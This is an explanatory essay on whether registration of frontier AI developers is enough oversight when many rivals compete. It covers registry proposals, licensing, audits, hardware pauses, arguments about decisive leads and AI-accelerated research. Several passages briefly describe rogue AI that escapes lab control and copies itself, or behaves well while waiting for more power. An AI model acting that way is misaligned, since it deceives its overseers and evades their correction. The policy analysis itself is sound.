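# Is Registration Enough Oversight When Many Rival Developers Build Advanced AI?

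## What does registration ask of an AI developer, and what stricter oversight is there?

Registration is one of the lightest ways for governments to oversee advanced artificial intelligence. A developer must tell a public authority who it is and what model it is building, but does not need approval to continue. Some people who are optimistic about AI think governments need little more than this, on the grounds that no single system or company can do irreparable harm if there are many rival developers and defenders have AI as good as the attackers'. *Preliminary Thoughts on AI Safety Regulation* (2024), an essay from the optimistic side, argues that decentralized power in AI seems safer and that requiring prior approval for everything would be massively onerous. Even that essay calls for independent audits of the leading laboratories, so not every optimist would stop at a register. Whether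 a register is enough depends partly on what it gives the authority that keeps it.

These rules apply to frontier developers, the companies and laboratories that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Definitions of the frontier differ. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) includes general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by academics, think-tank researchers and staff of several AI companies, includes highly capable general models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Danger is hard to measure in advance, so most proposals use a proxy, usually compute.

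Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. A developer can calculate the total from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. For example, ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations in a hundred days of continuous use. More compute generally means a more capable model, but the relationship is imprecise.

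Training adjusts a model's parameters, or weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights has the model. Developers of the most advanced models mostly keep the weights secret and let customers use the model over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run and alter the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

The optimists envision a multipolar world, in which several actors have comparable AI capabilities and none dominates. One danger they must guard against is a rogue AI, a system that pursues ends its developer and users did not intend and that resists correction.

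### What goes into the register

In July 2023 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, a short article by Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023). Hadfield was a law scholar who had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018, Cuéllar was the think tank's president, and O'Reilly was a technology publisher. They pointed out that officials knew only what companies chose to tell them about these models. Their registry would cover models with capabilities near and slightly above those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. Developers would keep the model itself and the data files.

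A developer that filed inadequate or deceptive information would, at a minimum, lose its registration. Deploying an unregistered model or buying its services would be unlawful. The scheme would add no other duties. Hadfield and colleagues expected it to help officials enforce existing laws, such as export controls and restrictions on biological weapons, and identify developers that were avoiding even a minimal duty and so deserved a closer look.

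McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, turned the idea into a full design, with Hadfield as one of the four authors. Under their example thresholds a developer must register a model that meets any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations;
- its training data came to at least 10¹⁴ tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one;
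- it uses at least 10¹² parameters while running;
- its training took at least 10²³ operations, and it either learned mainly from data on a high-risk subject or has shown that it lowers the barrier to entry there. The subjects are nuclear, chemical and biological technology, cyberattack, and an AI system's ability to copy or improve itself.

The authors chose thresholds that excluded every model deployed before 2024, and they expected to have to revise them because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. By the estimates they cite, it halves every eight or nine months. After two years, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using between a sixth and an eighth of the compute, and stay well under the threshold.

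In its filing, a developer gives its legal identity and emergency contacts, says whether outsiders can get the weights, data or code, and reports the number of parameters and training compute to within 10 percent and the amount of data to within 5 percent. It describes the model's architecture, or underlying design, in enough detail for an expert to tell the model from similar ones but not enough for a rival to copy it. It also explains how it protects the weights from theft, what the model is for, and how it monitors it for problems after release. The developer reports any safety evaluations it has run and what they found, including successful attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The authors judged the science of evaluation too immature to make any test compulsory, so a developer that tests little has little to report.

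Under McKernon and colleagues' proposal, developers would register a model before releasing it to the public, check their entries twice a year, and submit a complete new registration for any version that exceeds its predecessors by about a fifth in size, compute or data. They concede that a model can do harm before release, if it escapes control during testing or someone steals it, and that regulators step in earlier for drug trials, pesticides and nuclear plants. They still set the deadline at release, to spare developers from registering experiments that never become public. That is reasonable for misuse by the public, but it leaves a serious gap for rogue AI, since a system could escape control in the laboratory before its developer had to register it.

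Only approved officials could read the entries. The public would get a search page that shows whether a particular model is registered. Officials could use the entries to find the responsible person in an emergency, connect a report of harm to a specific model, forecast how capabilities will develop and write rules for the models that need them.

Registration would be enforced mainly through customers. Any business that uses a model above the threshold would have to verify that the model is registered, much as banks must verify who their clients are and American employers must verify that a new hire may work. Businesses that skipped the check would be fined, as would developers that failed to file. The developers' fines would be a share of annual turnover or a daily sum. The authors see little point in prosecuting ordinary users and count on phone makers, search engines and software firms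 to refuse unregistered models.

### What a filing cannot do

If a developer reports that its model gives real help with biological weapons, the registry rules in either proposal give officials no power to hold the model back. By reporting truthfully and on time, the developer has done everything those rules require, though other laws might apply. In the law review article *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, including Cuéllar (2024), compare registration to a "check-the-box activity" that lets a government monitor a limited set of activities and respond when something goes wrong. They think registration is most useful when the information feeds into a decision the government will actually make.

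*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes how registration can work as an "off-switch". If commercial buyers must confirm that a model's registration is valid, perhaps each time they use the model, an authority can quickly cut the model off from its paying customers by suspending the registration. An authority might do this when one developer discloses a dangerous capability that other developers have not yet checked for in their own models.

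This would let the state stop something, but only because it adds two things to the register: a duty on buyers to check it, and a right for the authority to suspend an honest registrant whose model looks dangerous. In the 2023 proposal, by contrast, a developer lost its registration for bad filings. Once an authority can withdraw registration because of risk, a developer needs the state's continuing consent to sell, which brings the scheme much closer to licensing. A statute may call a scheme registration even when it works like licensing. Guha and colleagues point out that the US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, but it first weighs each product's costs and benefits and can refuse.

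The switch also has a limited reach, since it works best where customers rent access through the developer. Other people already have copies of open-weight models on their own machines, and Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads one for its own use should have to check the register. A developer that keeps its best model in-house has no buyers of that model to lose.

Registry entries may also be false, and a regulator can often confirm a developer's claims only through an in-depth audit, which it may lack the staff or legal authority to carry out. American law already requires the sponsors of clinical trials to post their results in a federal database, and those who don't can be fined thousands of dollars a day. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which almost 55 percent of sampled trials broke the reporting rules, and officials avoided punishing anyone. There are far fewer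 frontier developers than drug trials, which should make enforcement easier, but the case shows that a reporting requirement achieves little if nobody enforces it.

Developers can also design their models to stay below a threshold. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia produced slower ones that fell below the limit. An AI developer might similarly train several models that each stay under the compute threshold and combine their outputs. Still, there is some evidence that hedge funds misreported less once they had to register, so a duty to file may improve conduct a little even when the regulator does nothing with the filings.

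### The ladder of oversight

The table lists stricter kinds of oversight in rough order of how much they intrude on a developer's work. Governments also combine them.

| Kind of oversight | What it lets the state see | What it lets the state stop |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Who is building which models, in the developers' own words | Sales of unregistered models, but nothing that is properly on the register |
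| Public disclosure | Similar facts, which researchers, journalists and customers can check too | Nothing directly |
| Incident reporting | Harms and dangerous behavior that have already come up | Nothing directly, though a report may justify action under other laws |
| Audits | Whether a developer's claims and safety practices hold up | Nothing, unless the law attaches a penalty to failure |
| Licensing of release | Evidence of safety before the public gets the model | The release |
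| Licensing of training | Plans and safeguards before the model exists | The training run |
| Monitoring of chips and data centers | Where large training runs could take place, including those of developers that never filed | Unlawful runs, if the state can also cut off the hardware |
| Single international project | All frontier work, because governments jointly run it | Any frontier work outside the project |

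Licensing is the only measure that lets the state refuse permission in advance. The first four rows are mostly ways of gathering information, and they support each other. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023), an earlier brief for policymakers, recommends starting with incident reporting, which needs few resources, and treats light registration as its complement. If three hospitals report the same failure, an agency needs some way to tell that they were using the same model and to find others that might have the same problem. The brief also recommends audits by outside firms under government supervision, much as a US board oversees company accountants. It warns that without this supervision, auditors may approve the developers' systems without proper scrutiny because the developers pay them.

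The distinction between licensing release and licensing development took shape in a 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues. It put registration and reporting alongside two other building blocks, safety standards and ways to make developers comply with them. Regulators could fine developers after a violation or require a license in advance. A license to release would work as it does for medicines, which a company may sell only after proper testing. Licenses to develop are rarer but have precedents. Experimental aircraft in the United States need special certification before anyone may test them, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register, undergo security checks and submit to inspections.

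The white paper gives several reasons why a license to release may not be enough. Thieves can steal a model before its release. Developers also try models out on hired testers and use them internally well before launch, which blurs the line between building a model and deploying it. They may never release some models, keeping them for their own research instead. A register that requires filing just before release would miss the same cases. Anderljung and colleagues still did not call for immediate licensing. They thought it would burden the models of 2023 out of proportion to the risk, and they wanted better safety standards and more expert regulators first.

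*Certified Safe* (2024) describes how one system might combine both licenses, modeled on the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft types. A firm that plans to train a model above a large compute threshold first applies for a training authorization. It submits the model's details, a timetable, an estimate of how capabilities will progress, and proof that the agreed security measures are in place. The regulator monitors training, during which it and the firm draw up a list of requirements for release and an experiment to test each one. The firm then runs the experiments, and if the results satisfy the regulator, the regulator issues a document that sets the conditions of lawful deployment. The first difficulty the paper lists is that a firm might deploy a model without permission, for example internally. In the United States this remains a proposal, and a paper from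 the Hoover Institution notes that a June 2026 executive order on sharing models with federal evaluators expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

Every form of oversight up to this point relies to some extent on developers coming forward. Monitoring hardware relies on this less, or not at all, because frontier training takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips in large buildings with heavy power and cooling needs, which are hard to hide. McKernon and colleagues considered asking developers for data center locations and hardware details, but decided against it because such a list would help saboteurs and spies, and governments do not always keep secrets well. They cite the 2015 breach of the US government's personnel office, which exposed 22.1 million records. Their registry would instead ask for total computing capacity, whether the model runs on the developer's own machines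 or a named cloud provider's, and perhaps a count of chips by type. This information would do much less to help officials find unregistered developers than to help them understand registered ones.

The last row of the table, a single international project, differs in kind from the others. Governments would build frontier AI together and forbid it elsewhere, which would end the competition among many developers that the optimists rely on for safety.

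## Why would many rival developers make registration enough?

Optimists who would stop at a register expect competition to do most of the work that a licensing authority would otherwise do. In its strongest form, their argument has five premises:

1. No developer gains a decisive lead, meaning an advantage large enough to override all its rivals acting together.
2. A rogue AI escalates slowly enough that people can notice its first misconduct and respond before the harm becomes irreversible.
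3. Defenders can hold off attackers if their AI is about as good as the attackers'.
4. Rival AI systems check one another more than they fail together.
5. Stricter control would cost more than the risk it removes.

If all five are true, the state needs to know only who is building what.

This argument combines points from writers who were mostly arguing about something other than registration. None of those discussed here makes the whole argument, and several want governments to do much more than list developers. The argument still matters because a government that stopped at registration would be relying on all five premises, whether or not its officials realized it.

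Optimists argue that a register would let officials warn software firms and hospitals to prepare when a developer is about to release a model that is much better at finding security holes. If the model later did harm, its victims could use the register to find out whom to sue. Optimists like lawsuits because they follow actual harm, so nobody has to judge a model's dangers in advance.

The register would do both jobs imperfectly. Filings in McKernon and colleagues' design are confidential and come just before release, so defenders would get a short warning at best, and only if officials passed it on. The register also lists developers, while the optimists mostly want to hold users responsible first. Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues that the law should pursue people who misuse a general-purpose tool and normally leave the toolmaker alone. Vitalik Buterin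 (2025), in *d/acc*, also starts with users, since they decide what to do with a model. But users may be anonymous, or too poor to pay for a catastrophe, so he would extend liability to the firms that offer a model as a service and to its developers, though the register would directly help only with developers.

### Many AIs instead of one

The idea that many AIs would be safer than one was part of OpenAI's founding. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others announced the organization in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, and Fortune (2015) described a plan to fund research for non-commercial use. In an interview with the journalist Steven Levy that month, Musk said "we want AI to be widespread". Altman reasoned that most people are good and can together contain the occasional villain, and he expected many AIs to stop bad actors in the same way. He feared a single, vastly stronger AI, because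 nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands. Altman was assuming that no system would dominate and that the rest would act as a check on a bad one.

Within a week, the blogger Scott Alexander replied with *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). It opens with an imaginary history in which anyone can build an atomic bomb from materials that nobody can control. Leaders celebrate because no country can monopolize the bomb, and they send instructions to every household. Both hemispheres are destroyed within a week. Ending a monopoly on a weapon makes people safer only if they can defend themselves against it, so Altman's reasoning also needs the premise about defenders.

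Alexander also objects that publishing discoveries could help a careless developer win the race. In his example, Dr. Good spends years testing an AI to make sure that its behavior is stable and beneficial, while Dr. Amoral skips the testing and finishes sooner. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give that side an advantage. If they publish their discoveries, however, Dr. Amoral can use them and has less work left to do.

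This objection is strongest if the first finished AI quickly outgrows every other, which researchers call a hard takeoff. In that case a lead of a few months decides the outcome, and the careless developer has that lead. If AI improves gradually, Dr. Amoral's system is still dangerous, but it faces many capable rivals, as Altman had in mind. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, accepted the objection conditionally in an email that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes. He wrote that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware. He thought OpenAI should become less open as powerful AI got closer, though he still favored sharing in the short term, partly to attract recruits.

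### Rough equality and time to react

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren Millidge, 2026) describes the world that Altman wanted more carefully. Millidge contrasts a future in which one AI controls everything with one in which many AIs of roughly equal power coexist in a "stable-ish equilibrium", or at least for a long time. He calls the discussion highly speculative. Whether the balance is stable or only long-lasting matters because a register that is adequate while developers are evenly matched may become inadequate soon after one pulls ahead.

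Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, is sympathetic to decentralization but doubts that the equality would last. He explained why in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that researches careers and global problems. Suppose one developer's AI is 10 percent more powerful than its nearest rival's. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, the leader will still be 10 percent ahead years later. If growth is faster than exponential, because stronger AI speeds up its own improvement, the gap widens even though both follow the same growth curve. His worst case is a sudden jump, such as one from an algorithm that only one developer has found. That developer could use it to find the next improvements before anyone else and then take over.

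Buterin has also seen how much work it takes to keep power spread out. Ethereum runs on several competing programs, and its community tries to keep any one from dominating. The largest program's share fell from above 70 percent to under 45 percent, which he credits to deliberate, coordinated effort rather than the market. AI might need similar effort, such as antitrust enforcement, which a register can inform but cannot carry out.

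*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case that there will be time to react. Published in 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, it accepts that AI methods may improve quickly. It argues that the effects on society will still take decades, because firms must first turn methods into products, and then people and organizations must change how they work. Electric generators had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines before they saw the gains.

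Narayanan and Kapoor also expect slow adoption to expose misbehavior, because organizations give a system important decisions only after it has performed reliably in less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible breaks traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory.

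This argument has two weak points. First, a system might behave well through every early stage because it is waiting for more power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they call it an engineering problem and think AI will also help people detect it. Second, slow adoption restrains only a system that gets its power from the jobs people give it. A rogue AI that escapes and copies itself doesn't need anyone to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on better cybersecurity and hardened infrastructure to contain such an AI, so in the case where fast escalation is most plausible, their argument depends on the strength of those defenses rather than on slow adoption.

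They also say they are describing the median outcome. A government could agree with them about what will probably happen and still want oversight for a less likely and much worse outcome. They reply that the risk of catastrophic misalignment is "speculative," meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research can help settle the matter. That is a good reason to gather evidence before imposing heavy restrictions, but it doesn't justify leaving developers to gather it themselves.

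### Defenders with the same tools

Howard, who co-founded the research group fast.ai, wrote his essay as a critique of the 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues. He argues that anyone with a complete copy of a powerful model can do far more with it than a customer using a restricted service. Under strict licensing, criminals and hostile states could still steal models or train their own, while most defenders would have only the restricted version. If everyone has full access, the many people who want to protect society can use the same tools as the few who want to harm it.

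He adds that a society can secure whatever an attacker would need. If a desktop DNA printer could produce a dangerous germ, securing all such printers would be a big job, but smaller and less invasive than policing every computer. He also expects AI to help find the weak spots, reasoning that an AI can't exploit a target it can't identify. But finding a weakness is often easier than fixing it, and an attacker needs only one serious weakness that defenders haven't fixed.

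Narayanan and Kapoor argue for putting defenses outside the model. If a scammer asks an AI to write a persuasive email to an office worker, the AI can't tell whether the message is marketing or fraud, because only the scammer knows how it fits with the other steps. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can still stop the scam. They also think AI often helps defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity at a given level of spending, a comparison known as the offense-defense balance. Software makers can test their own products and fix the holes before anyone attacks. Google, for example, has added language models to its tools for finding bugs in open-source software.

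By 2026 many more people were worried about this balance. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post Alexander wrote that year on his newer blog, Astral Codex Ten, describes AI as "maybe superhuman" at hacking and notes growing calls to ban open-weight models. Supporters of open models reply, much as Howard did, that criminals will get the models regardless, so everyone else should have them too.

Buterin's position is more conditional. He coined "d/acc" in late 2023 for a program of defensive, decentralized and democratic acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that favor defense, because he thinks a world that favors attackers will face a constant risk of catastrophe or submit permanently to whoever offers protection. In his example of a pandemic in 2042, monitoring of wastewater and social media catches most outbreaks early, cheap testers detect the virus in the air, and filters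 in buildings have already cut its spread. The disease then dies out if about 60 percent of people wear masks or stay home when their testers signal that they should. Most of that equipment has yet to be installed, so this defense will work only if somebody pays for it in time.

### Rivals as checks

In 2015, Altman claimed that other AIs would actively restrain a bad one. Later optimists more often make the weaker claim that depending on a few systems is fragile. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the computer worms that spread in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. If thousands of products rely on one AI model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an online essay, similarly argues that putting all advanced AI under one organization could attract ruthless people and outside attackers. It also predicts that one organization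 would spend less on probing for deceptive AI than many competing ones would together.

These are good reasons to prefer several developers to one, since a flaw in one system needn't spread to the rest. But the others might not notice a rogue system and stop it, and rivals who train on similar data with similar methods might share the same flaw.

### What control would cost

Howard mainly fears concentrated power. If only a few companies may build the strongest models, they will gain an advantage over everyone else, including the governments that regulate them. Companies would have a strong incentive to capture a licensing board, because it would decide who could build the most powerful technology. Howard also thinks the restrictions would fail. People can copy a stolen model at almost no cost, and in 2023 he estimated that training a leading model cost about $100 million, which many companies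 and most governments could afford. He argues that stopping them all would require surveillance of ordinary computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, which they define as attempts to limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, including licensing, export controls and bans on open-weight models. They argue that the knowledge needed to train capable models is already widespread and that falling costs keep making enforcement harder. They also argue that a society that relied on keeping AI scarce could neglect its other defenses and be unprepared when a model leaked. They prefer resilience, the ability to limit harm whoever causes it. They extended their case against extraordinary intervention in a 2026 essay.

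Buterin argues that safety rules based on training costs can quickly go out of date. California's failed 2024 AI safety bill, SB 1047, mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterward, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model near the frontier for about $6 million, and developers began to use more of their computing power to run models than to train them. The compute thresholds for a register, which McKernon and colleagues already expected to revise, would go out of date in the same way. Buterin also thinks that militaries are the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI, and he expects governments to exempt them from any safety rule. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

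### What optimists want besides a register

Buterin goes furthest, preferring a liability rule that would apply even to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks while causing a catastrophe. A power company or laboratory that could be ruined for leaving its systems open to attack would have a strong reason to build the defenses that the optimist argument depends on. But the same rule could bankrupt a hospital for ordinary carelessness, and lawsuits would not help after harm too large for anyone to pay for.

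If liability proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years, which he thinks could decide whether people stopped a runaway AI. One method would be to register industrial AI hardware and verify its location. A more elaborate version would put a component in each industrial AI chip, but not in consumer devices, that shuts the chip down unless three major international bodies sign an approval every week. At least one of those bodies would have no military ties. The same signatures would cover every chip, so nobody could quietly exempt a favored company or army.

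Buterin expects the hardware pause to place little burden on developers until someone uses it. But manufacturers would have to build the component into chips years before a crisis, and governments would have to agree on who signs. He is asking states to prepare for the possibility that a dangerous AI escalates faster than the defenses can handle. He describes both liability and the hardware pause as stopgaps, because work that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop about five years later.

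The other optimists ask for less, but still more than registration. Howard would require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, with advance safety checks and audits for some connections. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory reports of harmful incidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers. They credit the threat of losing a license with keeping self-driving car companies careful, but they oppose licensing the models themselves. They recommend promoting competition and open models only "cautiously", because these would make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever appeared.

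### Does the conclusion follow?

The argument needs all five premises to be true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each premise has a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. At 80 percent each, it is about 33 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject these numbers because they think there is no sound basis for putting probabilities on AI risk. The failure of one premise wouldn't guarantee a disaster, but it would remove part of the reason for thinking that a register is enough.

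The premises also depend on one another. On a simple cost-benefit view, a form of oversight that costs C and lowers the probability of a catastrophe by d is worth having if d × L is greater than C, where L is the size of the loss. The first four premises are reasons to think d is small. If defenders fall behind, or one developer pulls ahead, d increases, and a measure that looked too expensive may become worth having. The fifth premise therefore can't be settled permanently.

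Registration is enough only if every stricter measure fails this test, including the least burdensome ones. The optimists' strongest evidence about the downsides of stricter measures concerns licensing and nonproliferation, which limit who may build AI. Audits and incident reports take staff time and may burden small firms more than large ones, but they don't give a board the power to choose who competes. A law can also require them without a licensing system. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, although it is unclear exactly which events count. Someone could accept everything Howard says about concentrated power and still support audits and incident reports.

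Optimists have a further reason to want outside audits and incident reporting. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect, and officials can do that only if they find out in time. A register would help them see whether one developer was training much larger models than its rivals. But with registration alone, no outsider would check the safety results that developers filed, and nobody would have to tell officials if a customer's AI agent tried to copy itself to another company's servers.

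## Could one developer gain a lead the others cannot answer?

The optimists' first premise is that no developer will gain a decisive lead. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained how one might. His definition of a "decisive strategic advantage" is slightly stricter, requiring a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the whole world.

Bostrom argued that whether one project gains a decisive lead would depend mostly on how far ahead it is and how long AI takes to climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a hard takeoff of days or weeks, one project will probably finish the climb before the next one starts, because independent projects rarely reach the same point within days of each other. A climb of months or a few years could produce either one clear leader or several close rivals. To estimate typical gaps, he looked at past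 technology races. The Soviet Union tested a fission bomb four years after the United States, but its first thermonuclear test came less than a year after the American one.

The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to subdue the Soviet Union, so a large lead does not always bring dominance. Bostrom replied that a government needs many people to go along with an attempt to dominate, and those people have scruples and fear failure, while an AI system pursuing its own ends might have neither. His reply applies less well to a company that people still run, although such a company needs fewer people to agree if AI does most of its work.

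### What widens a lead and what closes it

The most discussed way for a lead to grow is AI that speeds up AI research. If a developer's models write its code and run its experiments, better models arrive sooner and then do more of the research. A rival with weaker models gets less help. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) note in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that such a loop could quickly give one state a massive advantage, and that rival states might attack to prevent it.

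Concentrated compute strengthens the loop. A developer with more chips can train larger models, test more ideas and, once its AI can do research, run more copies of that AI. Keeping its best model in-house also gives a developer an advantage, because if it sold the model, competitors' engineers could use it in their own work.

Other forces also help rivals catch up. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Staff who leave take knowledge with them, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. A rival can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had done this. Thieves can take secrets or model weights. Open-weight releases give everyone a capable model to study and build on. A follower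 also saves money by skipping the leader's failed experiments, and the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, as McKernon and colleagues pointed out.

Most of these forces depend on what the leader releases. If it keeps its best model internal, rivals can't copy that model's answers, and open-weight models help them only up to the level of the developers who published them. Departing staff and theft still spread secrets. Better security keeps dangerous models away from criminals, but it also protects the leader's lead.

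### How a constant gap in time can become a large gap in power

A simple illustrative model shows how a lead in time becomes a lead in power. Suppose two developers follow the same exponential path, with capability doubling every d months and the rival L months behind. After t months the leader's capability is 2^(t/d) and the rival's is 2^((t−L)/d), so the leader is 2^(L/d) times as capable.

| Capability doubles every | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
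|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 3.5 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 10.8 times |
| 2 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |

The two middle rows use estimated doubling times for one kind of ability. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. The online post *METR Time Horizons* reports an original doubling time of seven months and one of about 3.5 months for more recent models. It warns that the measure covers only coding, which developers concentrate on.

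The same formula applies to Buterin's example of a developer that stays 10 percent ahead. A 10 percent advantage is a lead of about seven weeks at d = 12, but only about eight days at d = 2. The advantage stays at 10 percent as progress speeds up only if the rival keeps shortening its delay.

The formula leaves out several factors. A shortage of chips for experiments may slow progress, or each new idea may take more work than the last, and either would lengthen d. Catching up may be easier than leading, which would shorten L. Capability also differs from power, since a model that can handle tasks eight times as long doesn't make its owner eight times as strong. Even an eightfold advantage over each rival may not be enough against nine rivals who pool their efforts, though it is unclear how much pooling would help, since many weaker systems may not add up to one stronger one.

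### How far apart the developers are

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, up from three months in Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate. Epoch AI also found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

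The table shows Epoch AI's scores for some leading models of spring 2026. The last column converts each gap into months, using Epoch AI's estimate that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024.

| Model | Developer | Score | Approximate distance behind GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 | none |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 156.6 | 2 months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 156.2 | 3 months |
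| Muse Spark | Meta | 155.1 | 4 months |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | Moonshot, China | 151.6 | 7 months |
| Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | Alibaba, China | 150.2 | 8 months |

The margins of error for the American models overlap, so their order means little. Kimi K2.6 comes out seven months behind, yet the average for open-weight models was four. The difference may come partly from the frontier moving faster than 14 points a year in 2026 and partly from the method. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that developers release models at irregular intervals and two models rarely get the same score. So an analyst has to compare the lagging model with the next model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth trend line, and each choice gives a different number of months.

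Other measures put China closer. In April 2026 DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index report concluded that the performance gap between the United States and China had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model 2.7 percent ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). The Stanford finding does not necessarily contradict Epoch AI, because a small difference in scores can still take months to make up.

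Developers have since replaced many of these models. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, both released that month. Public evidence suggests that the leading American developers are close together, that the best open-weight and Chinese models are some months behind, and that no developer has anything close to a decisive lead.

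Public evidence covers only the models that outsiders can test. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. These sources said the companies have struggled to make the models safe enough to release, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

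The report suggests that the two companies are further ahead of everyone else than the public scores show. It is not evidence that either is pulling away from the other, because both have unreleased models. Suppose a follower is four months behind the leader's public model, and the leader has already used a better one in-house for four months. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the leader's real advantage is about 4.9 times, compared with 2.2 times between the public models. The follower may have unreleased models too, which would shrink the leader's advantage.

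### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

*Research acceleration* (2026), a September post by OpenAI, reports that agents do a growing share of the work in the company's research organization. Until June 2026, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human work. The company also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities, and only a tiny part of the agents' output went to high-level planning.

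On November 18 OpenAI published newer figures on how often agents finished research tasks without human help. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

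These figures measure activity and success on individual tasks, not how much faster the models improve. OpenAI warned in September that the overall pace would probably lag behind the figures. As agents take over the easy parts of the work, the hard parts take up more of researchers' time and slow the rest. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had also grown a great deal.

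METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and they tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

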